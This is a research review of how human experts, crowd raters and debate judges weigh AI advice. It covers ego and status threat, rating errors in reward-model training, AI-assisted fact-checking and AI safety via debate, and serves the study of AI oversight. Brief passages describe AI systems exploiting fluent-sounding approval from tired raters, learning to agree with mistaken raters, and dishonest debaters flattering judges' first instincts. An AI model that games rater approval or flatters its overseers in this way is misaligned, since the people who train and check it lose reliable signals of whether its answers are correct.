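With constant advice, self-perceived experts started slightly ahead of everyone else but finished 12 points behind. Many of their refusals did no harm because they had already picked a good option. But they also turned down advice that would have corrected poor choices. When advice was sometimes withheld, they finished 9 points higher. Their first choices account for 6 of those points, though the improvement was still statistically significant after Wolczynski and colleagues adjusted for those choices.

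Withholding advice seems to have preserved the experts' willingness to listen, not increased it. When their first choice was poor, experts who received constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those who had gaps in the advice accepted 61% early on and 67% later. The later difference of 26 points is statistically significant, but the decline under constant advice is not quite significant ($p = 0.08$) and is based on a small number of decisions.

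Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to burden. They argue that a confident person has to reconcile each recommendation with her own view, so she gets a rest when the AI gives none. Self-perceived experts did report about a fifth less burden when the AI sometimes gave no recommendation, while other participants reported no change. However, in the statistical analysis, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. The effect left after accounting for burden was close to zero, but this was a single estimate for experts and non-experts, whose acceptance had moved in opposite directions, so it could be near zero even if the effect among experts was large.

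The burden ratings may also reflect participants' rejection of the advice or their doubts about the AI. Participants gave the ratings at the end, when those who had rejected a lot of advice might have remembered it as tiresome. One of the three statements they rated was "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI", which is as much about doubt as about effort. They had some reason to doubt the constantly advising AI, since it sometimes told people who had picked a good option to choose the other one. A self-perceived expert who was fairly sure of her choice could reasonably have concluded that the AI advised against good answers.

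The researchers tested five other explanations and found no support for any of them:

- Actual skill did not predict who responded well to the gaps, but perceived skill did.
- Constantly advised experts who had faced more disagreement from the AI did not accept less of its advice later.
- The gaps did not make experts more confident in the AI, as they might have if rarer advice had seemed more valuable.
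- The gaps did not change experts' confidence in their own first choices.
- Before the first gap, experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates, so the favourable description of selective advice did not seem to be enough on its own.

The researchers did not measure ego threat, but some of these checks bear on it. If contradiction had hurt the experts' pride, those the AI contradicted more often would probably have resisted it more. But their acceptance fell by 11 points, compared with 19 points among those it contradicted less often. This comparison covers only a few dozen people, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect of pride. It also seems unlikely that the experts belittled the AI, because their average confidence in its advice in the last two decisions was 78 out of 100 with constant advice and 76 with gaps.

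Overconfidence does not fully explain their behaviour either. Constantly advised experts rated their confidence in their own last two choices at 70 on average, and 65% of those choices were good. The other participants rated theirs at 47, although 61% were good. Much of the difference in acceptance may therefore come from novices doubting themselves too much. On average, the experts had more confidence in the AI's recommendations than in their own choices, yet they usually kept their own. They may have found reconsidering too much trouble, or they may have wanted to make the decision themselves.

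Under that second possibility, ego threat may still play some part. Harari and Amir found that people felt more threatened by help they had not asked for, and an AI that comments on every decision may imply, more than one that comments occasionally, that the user always needs help. To separate this effect from burden, researchers could let experts request advice as often as the constant adviser gives it. Requested advice should still wear experts out if the problem is effort, but should bother them less if the problem is implied criticism.

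The gaps in advice also lowered accuracy in the middle four decisions from 91% to 83% across all participants, because the withheld advice was good. A real system would presumably stay silent when it was unsure, but the overseer would then have to decide those cases, which may be the hardest, without help.

### Who takes the blame

Legal and professional responsibility can lead experts to give algorithmic advice either more or less weight. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this as evidence that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges.

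In interviews, the most experienced IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's study expressed more concern than less experienced workers about being accountable for unintended consequences of following the tool's advice. People may excuse a novice for following the recommended procedure but expect an expert to have known better.

An expert can have good reason to reject an AI's advice even when doing so makes her organisation's decisions less accurate. Suppose she thinks the AI's answer is 80% likely to be right and her own is 70% likely. If colleagues would blame her twice as much for an error she made by following the AI as for one of her own, her expected blame is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if she follows it and 0.3 if she keeps her own answer. She can therefore expect less blame if she rejects the AI's answer, even if she doesn't feel threatened by its ability and judges its accuracy correctly.

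Liability and status threat are difficult to separate in the field, because a public mistake can both expose an expert to a lawsuit and lower her colleagues' respect for her. An experiment could separate them by guaranteeing experts that nobody will hold them responsible for errors, while still letting colleagues see how often the AI outperformed each expert.

### Threats to professional identity

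A radiologist who has spent years learning to read X-rays may see that skill as part of who she is. An AI that reads them better could threaten her view of her own competence (a form of ego threat), her recognition as an expert (a form of status threat) or the autonomy of her profession. In a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues, cited by Wolczynski and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice from an AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A threat to identity could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary confidence in a diagnosis.

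*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) measured the threat itself in a survey of about 200 medical students and physicians. Those who felt that a hypothetical AI threatened doctors' recognition or capabilities were more resistant to it. But students felt more threatened than experienced physicians, the opposite of what we would expect if threat grew with expertise. This may be because students have more of their careers ahead of them. The survey also measured attitudes, not whether anyone rejected good advice.

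Gaube and colleagues also asked doctors how strongly they identified with their profession. Radiologists still rated advice labelled as AI lower after adjustment for this and other personal differences, though the lower ratings did not noticeably affect their diagnoses. A better test of identity threat would be whether the radiologists who identified most strongly with their profession marked the AI advice down the most.

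### How much of the expert effect is status threat

None of these studies measured both how threatened experts felt and how they used an AI's advice, so none of the expert effect can yet be confidently attributed to status threat. The available evidence suggests that status threat accounts for a small share of the effect in the experiments. Self-perceived experts accepted constant advice 35 points less often than other participants, although they were working alone online with no colleagues to impress. By comparison, participants in Almog's Prolific experiment switched to the AI's answer on 4.5 percentage points fewer images when someone would review their choices. The tasks and measures differed too much for an exact comparison, but experts do not seem to need an audience to discount advice heavily.

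Status threat could still add to the discount in a hospital or a laboratory, where colleagues can see whose judgment the AI has corrected. Ego threat is harder to rule out, because it could also arise in anonymous experiments and with human advisers. The security professionals may have discounted both human and algorithmic advice to protect their self-image. But overconfidence would lead to the same result, and researchers have measured overconfidence directly in similar officials.

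A more decisive experiment would give radiologists and less specialised doctors advice from the same AI, with the same record of accuracy on the cases they were judging. Some doctors in each group would read that the AI had beaten leading radiologists in a contest, and others that it had beaten leading heart specialists. If only the radiologists gave the AI's advice less weight after reading that it had beaten radiologists, threat would be the most likely reason. Repeating the experiment with colleagues watching would show how much of that threat concerned status.

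## Human raters who check AI answers with AI help

A rater judges whether an AI's answer to someone's question is good, whereas a radiologist who consults software makes her own decision about the patient. Developers use these ratings to decide whether a system is fit for use and to train it to produce more of what raters approve. As AI answers become harder to check, developers also give raters AI help, such as a second system that searches the web for evidence. If wounded pride or fear of losing status changes a rater's judgments, it can affect everyone who uses the system she helped train.

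### How a rating error reaches the AI

Suppose an AI tells a user that a bridge opened in 1931. A second AI, used for fact-checking, finds some web pages and concludes that the date is right. A human rater reads the answer and the evidence, then marks the answer as accurate or inaccurate. Since people can't rate every answer, developers use their ratings to train a reward model, an AI that predicts how a person would rate an answer. The reward model scores many more answers, and the developers adjust the original AI so that its answers score higher. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the human raters are typically crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

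Errors can enter at every step:

- The AI can give a wrong answer.
- The assistant can miss the mistake, particularly if it resembles the AI it is checking and has the same blind spots.
- The rater can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, because of poor discrimination or a strong response bias.
- A majority vote among several raters removes some individual mistakes, but not those that most of the raters share.
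- The reward model can learn the raters' biases along with their knowledge, and apply both to answers that nobody has checked.

Developers can sometimes trace raters' biases afterwards. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each rating affected a reward model and can detect such biases in the training data.

### What accuracy hides

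Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A rater accepts 85% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She labels 765 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones properly, so 82.5% of her labels are right. A second rater tells correct answers from wrong ones equally well ($d'$ is about 1.3 for both) but is more inclined to reject answers, perhaps because she resents the AI. She accepts 70% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so only 70.8% of her labels are right. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would get 90% of the labels right.

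| Rater | Labels that are right | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 82.5% | 60 | 135 | 5.0% |
| Hostile rater | 70.8% | 78 | 270 | 3.4% |
| Accepts everything | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

The rater who catches the most errors has the lowest accuracy, and the one who accepts every answer without checking has the highest. This happens because accuracy counts missed errors and needless rejections equally, and so many of the AI's answers are correct that needless rejections make up most of the raters' mistakes. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the AI improves. If 99% of its answers were correct, the first rater would score about 85%, while one who accepted everything would score 99%.

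A developer needs to know both error rates and how much harm each kind of error does. The first rater rejects 135 correct answers to catch 60 wrong ones, so she is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The hostile rater catches 18 more wrong answers but rejects another 135 correct ones, so her extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7.5 times as much harm. That might well be true of instructions to a power station, but probably not of film trivia.

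Voting can help, as long as the raters make their mistakes independently. Three raters like the first one, deciding by majority, would accept 94% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones, and 91% of their labels would be right. Three hostile raters would get only 79% right. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it can't remove a bias that all three share, and it can't help much if all three have read the same misleading verdict from an assistant.

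Hostility has a different effect on training. Suppose the AI's reward is its chance of approval. With the first rater, a correct answer is 45 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one, and with the hostile rater the difference is 48 points. A rater who dislikes all AI answers equally therefore lowers the AI's scores but still rewards it more for being right. If her job is to choose the better of two AI answers, her dislike doesn't affect her choice. By contrast, the person who accepts everything rewards the AI equally for right and wrong answers.

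Hostility toward the AI is more dangerous when it falls unevenly across answers. Suppose a rater is mistaken about something, and accepts 60% of the answers that repeat her mistake but only 50% of those that correct it. Training on her ratings would reward the AI for agreeing with her. She might rate this way because being corrected by a machine hurts her pride, or because she thinks she is right. Users seem to mind how an AI treats them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), they rated an assistant with an "objective" persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than an ordinary assistant or either of two flattering ones. Rating an assistant low for respect and marking a correct answer wrong are separate judgments, but a developer who trained on overall approval could easily mix the two.

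Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that ratings and training can make each other worse. Tired overseers approve answers that sound fluent, training on those approvals makes the AI's answers more fluent and easier to skim, and overseers then check them even less. They describe the human rater as a part of the reward process that an AI can exploit. This is an argument, not an experimental result. It requires only that approval doesn't always match correctness and that developers train on approval, so it doesn't depend on the AI intending anything.

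### Help that works mainly when the AI is right

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what kind of AI help improves ratings. They recruited people through Prolific to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater, which searched the web, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

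The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of those judgments that agreed was the measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

Jain and colleagues then asked whether AI help could make people better at the difficult sentences. They drew raters from the same pool, including some from the first round, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work.

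| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so it did not reliably improve their overall accuracy. Only evidence without a verdict improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people with this help voted on the difficult sentences, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

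Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict relied on it too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right, giving the wrong label in 14% of the cases where it was right. Some of that under-reliance was reasonable, because the AI was wrong about four in ten of these sentences and the researchers had warned raters that it could mislead them. The study did not measure how raters felt about the AI. Raters were also more accurate than the AI on the difficult sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how people react to an AI that outperforms them.

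The benefit of AI help disappeared in a later round with raters from the same pool. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute the unaided raters' improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Deference explains the harm from the verdicts more easily than resentment does. These raters had become better than the AI at the difficult sentences, so giving its verdict more weight would make them less accurate.

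Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar gains on a wider range of problems. They collected 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Participants answered the questions themselves, a slightly different task from rating an AI's answers. In the main comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people recruited through Prolific got 49.9%. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but the experiment was far too small to tell whether a gain of that size was real.

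Adding human judgment could not have improved much on the AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect choice between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to when it needed help. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

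Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for a group of questions on which the AI was unsure. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but the figures alone don't establish that, because people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong, and we would expect poor suggestions to help less than good ones. The researchers found better evidence when they read individual responses. People tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

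In another kind of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This improved answers about long texts by 25 points but did not improve detection of deception, the kind of problem that matters most for oversight. When a suspicious conversation appeared to be about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and never asked anyone whether the other party was being deceptive. A rater who follows such guidance can do every step properly and still miss the deception.

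### Checking that ends in agreement

Raters often know an AI is better informed than they are. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with people who knew the AI was usually, but not always, right. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation into Lojban, a constructed language. The AI answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

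In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with the AI before answering. They were right 69% of the time and would have done better by copying the AI's original answers. In another version of the task, people first saw AI-written arguments for both answers, and their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the AI's. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that these arguments improved accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong.

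People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each judged 48 questions. They stated their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their confidence, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a final judgment. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

After all this work, participants were about as accurate as the AI alone. They were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after they read it, and on average rose again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. They did end up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their checking had some value.

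Across all the wrong answers, people who find useful evidence and interpret it correctly should on average become less confident, even though an individual who looks for evidence against an answer and finds none can reasonably become more confident. The increase in confidence therefore suggests that participants read the evidence too favourably, or that online sources happened to make the AI's mistakes look correct. Recchia and colleagues favour the first explanation, confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support.

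The same model that had made the mistakes also suggested the research questions. When experts reviewed its suggestions for the answers it got wrong, they judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. If an assistant does not detect an error, its suggestions will often fail to direct anyone else to it.

None of this looks much like wounded pride. Participants were laypeople given questions about surgery and law, so they had little reason to feel that the AI's greater knowledge reflected badly on them. One explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The 6-point shortfall in the first experiment could include some defensive rejection, but it could equally come from confusing conversations or unfounded hunches, and the researchers did not measure whether participants felt threatened.

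Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people chatting with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On the factual knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't converse with the AI at all, and each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so talking to the AI didn't necessarily do harm. But the finding casts doubt on the idea that people succeeded by cross-examining the AI.

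Answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest could explain people's good results more simply. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the AI is right about 60% of all the questions, including 60% of those she doesn't know. Her score is 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 72%, which beats the AI even though she never detects an error on a question she couldn't have answered herself. Her advantage disappears once the AI can correctly answer every question she can. This explanation doesn't fit Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. The reanalysis found no link between accuracy and conversation length on that task.

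### Whether sceptics make better raters

If ordinary raters agree with AI too readily, people who distrust it might check its answers better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

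Workers with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

However, the mix of figures favoured sceptics. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven figures, four of which were wrong. With that mix, the first rater in the earlier example would label 71% of the figures correctly and the hostile rater 75%. The first rater was more accurate when 90% of the answers were correct, and the hostile rater is more accurate only if more than about 45% are wrong. Beck and colleagues therefore showed that sceptics catch more errors, but not that they would rate a good AI more accurately.

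The results also do not show that distrust itself improves checking, because the researchers measured attitudes and did not change them. Sceptics may simply be more careful people. A similar limit applies to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). In that study, participants departed further from an AI's scores if they thought that they or the average person could spot deception better than the AI. That belief may sometimes reflect pride, but it was stronger in the low-accuracy condition than in the high-accuracy one, so it was at least partly a response to information.

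Knowledge mattered a great deal. Workers caught 82% of figures with miscopied digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules for what to count. A rater who doesn't understand such a rule can catch the error only by guessing or by rejecting many figures.

Workers also rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when rejecting took more effort. Half of them had to type in the right value for each figure they rejected. Judging by acceptance rates alone, one might have concluded that these workers trusted the AI more. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

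Crowd workers who began with three wrong figures were no more suspicious of the later ones than those who began with three correct figures. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people do lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but their participants saw the true result beside each forecast, while nobody told the crowd workers which figures were wrong.

### What nobody has tested

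No published experiment appears to have manipulated ego threat or status threat while people rated AI answers with AI help. The studies of fact-checkers, freelancers and emissions tables did not measure either threat. How much these threats distort such ratings is therefore unknown, and any estimate has to come from other settings.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) measured threat to self-worth in a scenario about checking loan applications with either an AI or a colleague. But participants only read about a mistake their team had made, and the researchers studied how responsible they felt for it, not how well they could check a loan. Almog's experiments, in which some people knew that their use of an AI would be reviewed, came closer to testing status threat. His participants, however, decided whether to use an AI's answer in their own work, not whether an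 answer was good on behalf of the AI's developer.

Almog's results nevertheless allow a rough estimate. When freelancers expected a review, they switched to the AI's answer in 56% of disagreements, down from 64%, and they got no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the first rater in the earlier example had the same shift in response bias, she would accept about 80% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. She would catch 8 more wrong answers but reject about 49 more correct ones, so her accuracy would fall from 82.5% to about 78%. The hostile rater's response bias differs from the first rater's by about two and a half times this shift, which is a much stronger reaction than anyone has measured.

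The evidence suggests that crowd raters are more likely to accept too many AI answers than to resent the AI. They usually work alone and anonymously, and few have built a reputation on the tasks they check, such as emissions tables or Lojban grammar. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had not taken the attitude survey were recruited much as raters usually are, and they performed like the workers with favourable views of AI. Confirmation bias and the effort of correcting mistakes would push raters towards approval even if they did not feel threatened by the AI.

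Crowd work can still threaten a rater's standing if the platform ranks workers or records how often they follow the AI, but the effect would depend on what her employer values. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI chose annotators who often agreed with one another to help train GPT-3. A rater who expects her colleagues to follow the AI's verdict might also follow it to keep her job, though nobody seems to have tested this.

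Specialists have more at stake than crowd raters. A surgeon who rates an AI's surgical advice is judging a possible rival in her own field, and her colleagues may learn how often she disagreed with it. An assistant that comments unasked could add to the threat, as Harari and Amir found with other kinds of unrequested help. These findings suggest that specialists would reject more good answers than crowd raters with the same knowledge. But specialists also know more, so some of their extra rejections would be correct, and a study that only counted rejections could wrongly attribute those to threat.

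A large experiment with specialists found the opposite of hostility. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's work in their own subject. The teachers read that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade. They also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right, so they could easily work out whether the work deserved an 8 or a 2.

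When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no reliable difference. The extra deference to harsh AI grades seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those most confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

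Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the deference to a belief that the AI was competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers on average rated the AI grader as less able than the human one. The experiment is also a weak test of status threat, because nothing suggested that the AI graded better than the teachers. And because every grade the teachers reviewed was wrong, the results can't show whether they were poor at telling right grades from wrong ones or generally inclined to leave an AI's harsh grades alone.

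## Human judges of debates between AI systems

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who checks one AI's answer is usually in the position of a consultancy judge. In debate, she has a second AI to help her find flaws in the first one's case. The usefulness of that help depends partly on how she reacts when it shows that she was wrong.

### What debate assumes of its judge

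*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to compete for a human judge's verdict. Each AI states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is right, an AI trained to win should learn to be honest, even about questions the judge could not answer alone.

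Suppose an AI gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent divides that half again. After about 20 steps, the two AIs are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates can settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE) even if the judge can do only quick checks.

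The judge in that proof is an algorithm with no opinions, but people show belief bias, judging an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues therefore ask whether any argument could persuade a human judge to reject a false statement she believes. They think that debate works only if judges are good enough, and that only experiments can show whether people are.

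Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone reveals her bias could reach unbiased verdicts. If she refuses to accept arguments against her view, the AI systems could learn to win by appealing to her bias. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves judgments above some threshold of ability and worsens them below it, though they call this an intuition.

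Debate can also fail with an open-minded judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so tangled that the honest AI cannot efficiently show the judge where the error is. In early experiments with human judges, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer debates in which human debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see.

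### How debate might change the threat

No published experiment has measured status threat or ego threat in judges of AI debates, so we have to infer their effects from how debate works. The judge decides who wins, which may make the AI systems' superior knowledge easier to accept. Whichever answer she first prefers, one of the AIs argues for it. If that answer turns out to be wrong, she may be less embarrassed because a capable AI defended it too.

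But the judge must still sometimes admit that her first opinion was wrong, and the AI debater that agrees with her gives her arguments for keeping it. If she has recorded that opinion where colleagues can see it, changing her mind could also lower her status.

A judge who resents AI in general can give less weight to everything both sides say. Suppose she starts by thinking the wrong answer is three times as likely as the right one. The honest AI's arguments should multiply the odds of the right answer by 12, and the dishonest AI's should halve them, so the odds should rise sixfold, from 1:3 to 2:1. If she gives an argument only half its proper weight, the factor by which it changes the odds is replaced by its square root, so 12 becomes about 3.5.

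| Judge | Chance she gives the right answer before the debate | Chance she gives it afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both AIs' arguments properly | 25% | 67% | Right |
| Gives both AIs half weight | 25% | 45% | Wrong |
| Gives half weight only to the AI that contradicts her | 25% | 37% | Wrong |
| Weighs both properly but starts out surer | 10% | 40% | Wrong |

General resentment of AI therefore leaves more of the decision to the judge's first opinion, which can harm the verdict only if that opinion was wrong. As the last row shows, a judge with no pride at stake can keep the same wrong answer because she was surer of it to begin with, so researchers can't identify wounded pride from verdicts alone.

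Training could make the problem better or worse. If judges dislike being corrected, a dishonest AI might learn to tell them that their first instinct was sound, while an honest one might learn to correct them tactfully. Annoyance also may not make a judge reason worse. Irving and colleagues cite a study in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and planets outside the solar system. Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, such as whether or not people had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements on the topic and rated their confidence. Next, they read a debate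 in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and they answered the specific question again.

In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, with 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. Chance could explain the difference between these two groups' final accuracies, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Consultancy participants also questioned the AI themselves, while debate participants only read a transcript, so the number of AI systems was not the only difference. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

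After the debate, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among participants who started with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who started with the false one. The second group gained more mainly because more of its members had first chosen the wrong specific statement. Of those 36 people, 13 switched to the right one, compared with 6 of 18 in the first group. A mistaken general belief did not seem to make people harder to correct, although the groups were small and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

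People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more than confident people, but this difference could be due to chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Of the people who read a debate on the question they were answering, 61% were right afterwards, compared with 74% of those who then rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, but accuracy did not improve.

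In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but this result is too uncertain to establish that.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which people had stronger opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued every side with access to reference sources, and participants could question it in both formats.

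| Judges' prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to consultancy, in which a single AI made mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges finished about 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, and sceptics about 5 points higher. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges benefited most, but the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, and neither was the sceptics' 5-point gap.

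The percentages in both papers can be converted into counts of how many people changed their minds, and in which direction.

| Study and format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
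| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultant disagreed with judge | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultant agreed with judge | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |

Debate helped because fewer judges abandoned a right answer than in consultancy. It did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges in either study. People seem more likely to keep their initial answer, right or wrong, when an AI defends it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 75% of judges who started with a wrong answer gave it up when a single AI correctly contradicted them, compared with 45% in debate, where another AI defended that answer. Among judges who started with a right answer, 51% gave it up when a single AI wrongly contradicted them, compared with 15% in debate.

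Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In both studies it was wrong about half the time, to represent an AI that nobody has reason to trust. If Rahman and colleagues' judges reacted the same way to a more accurate consultant, they would do better with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate may still be worth using with a more accurate AI if the AI's rare errors are serious or deliberate, because judges who hear only one side are easily talked out of right answers.

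### Pride or prior belief

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed their answers in 133 of the 223 consultancies in which the AI contradicted them (60%), compared with 31 of the 225 in which it agreed (14%). This suggests that judges often gave in to an AI that disagreed with them, and people defending their pride would have done so less often. Rahman and colleagues suggest instead that people often resist such an AI, because judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed. But accuracy fell because most judges had started out right, so an AI that contradicted them was usually wrong.

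Judges resisted correction more in debate, where over half of those who started out wrong kept their answer. But the opposing AI gave them new reasons to keep it, so we would expect this even without any threat to their self-image. Beliefs about COVID-19 can be part of a person's political identity, which might make correction more painful, yet debate corrected sceptics (38 of 82) about as often as mainstream judges (36 of 83).

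Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were harder to correct when they were more confident. Debate changed 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence. This pattern could reflect ego defence, because admitting a confident mistake may hurt more. It could equally reflect ordinary prior belief, since someone who is surer of an answer should need stronger evidence to abandon it.

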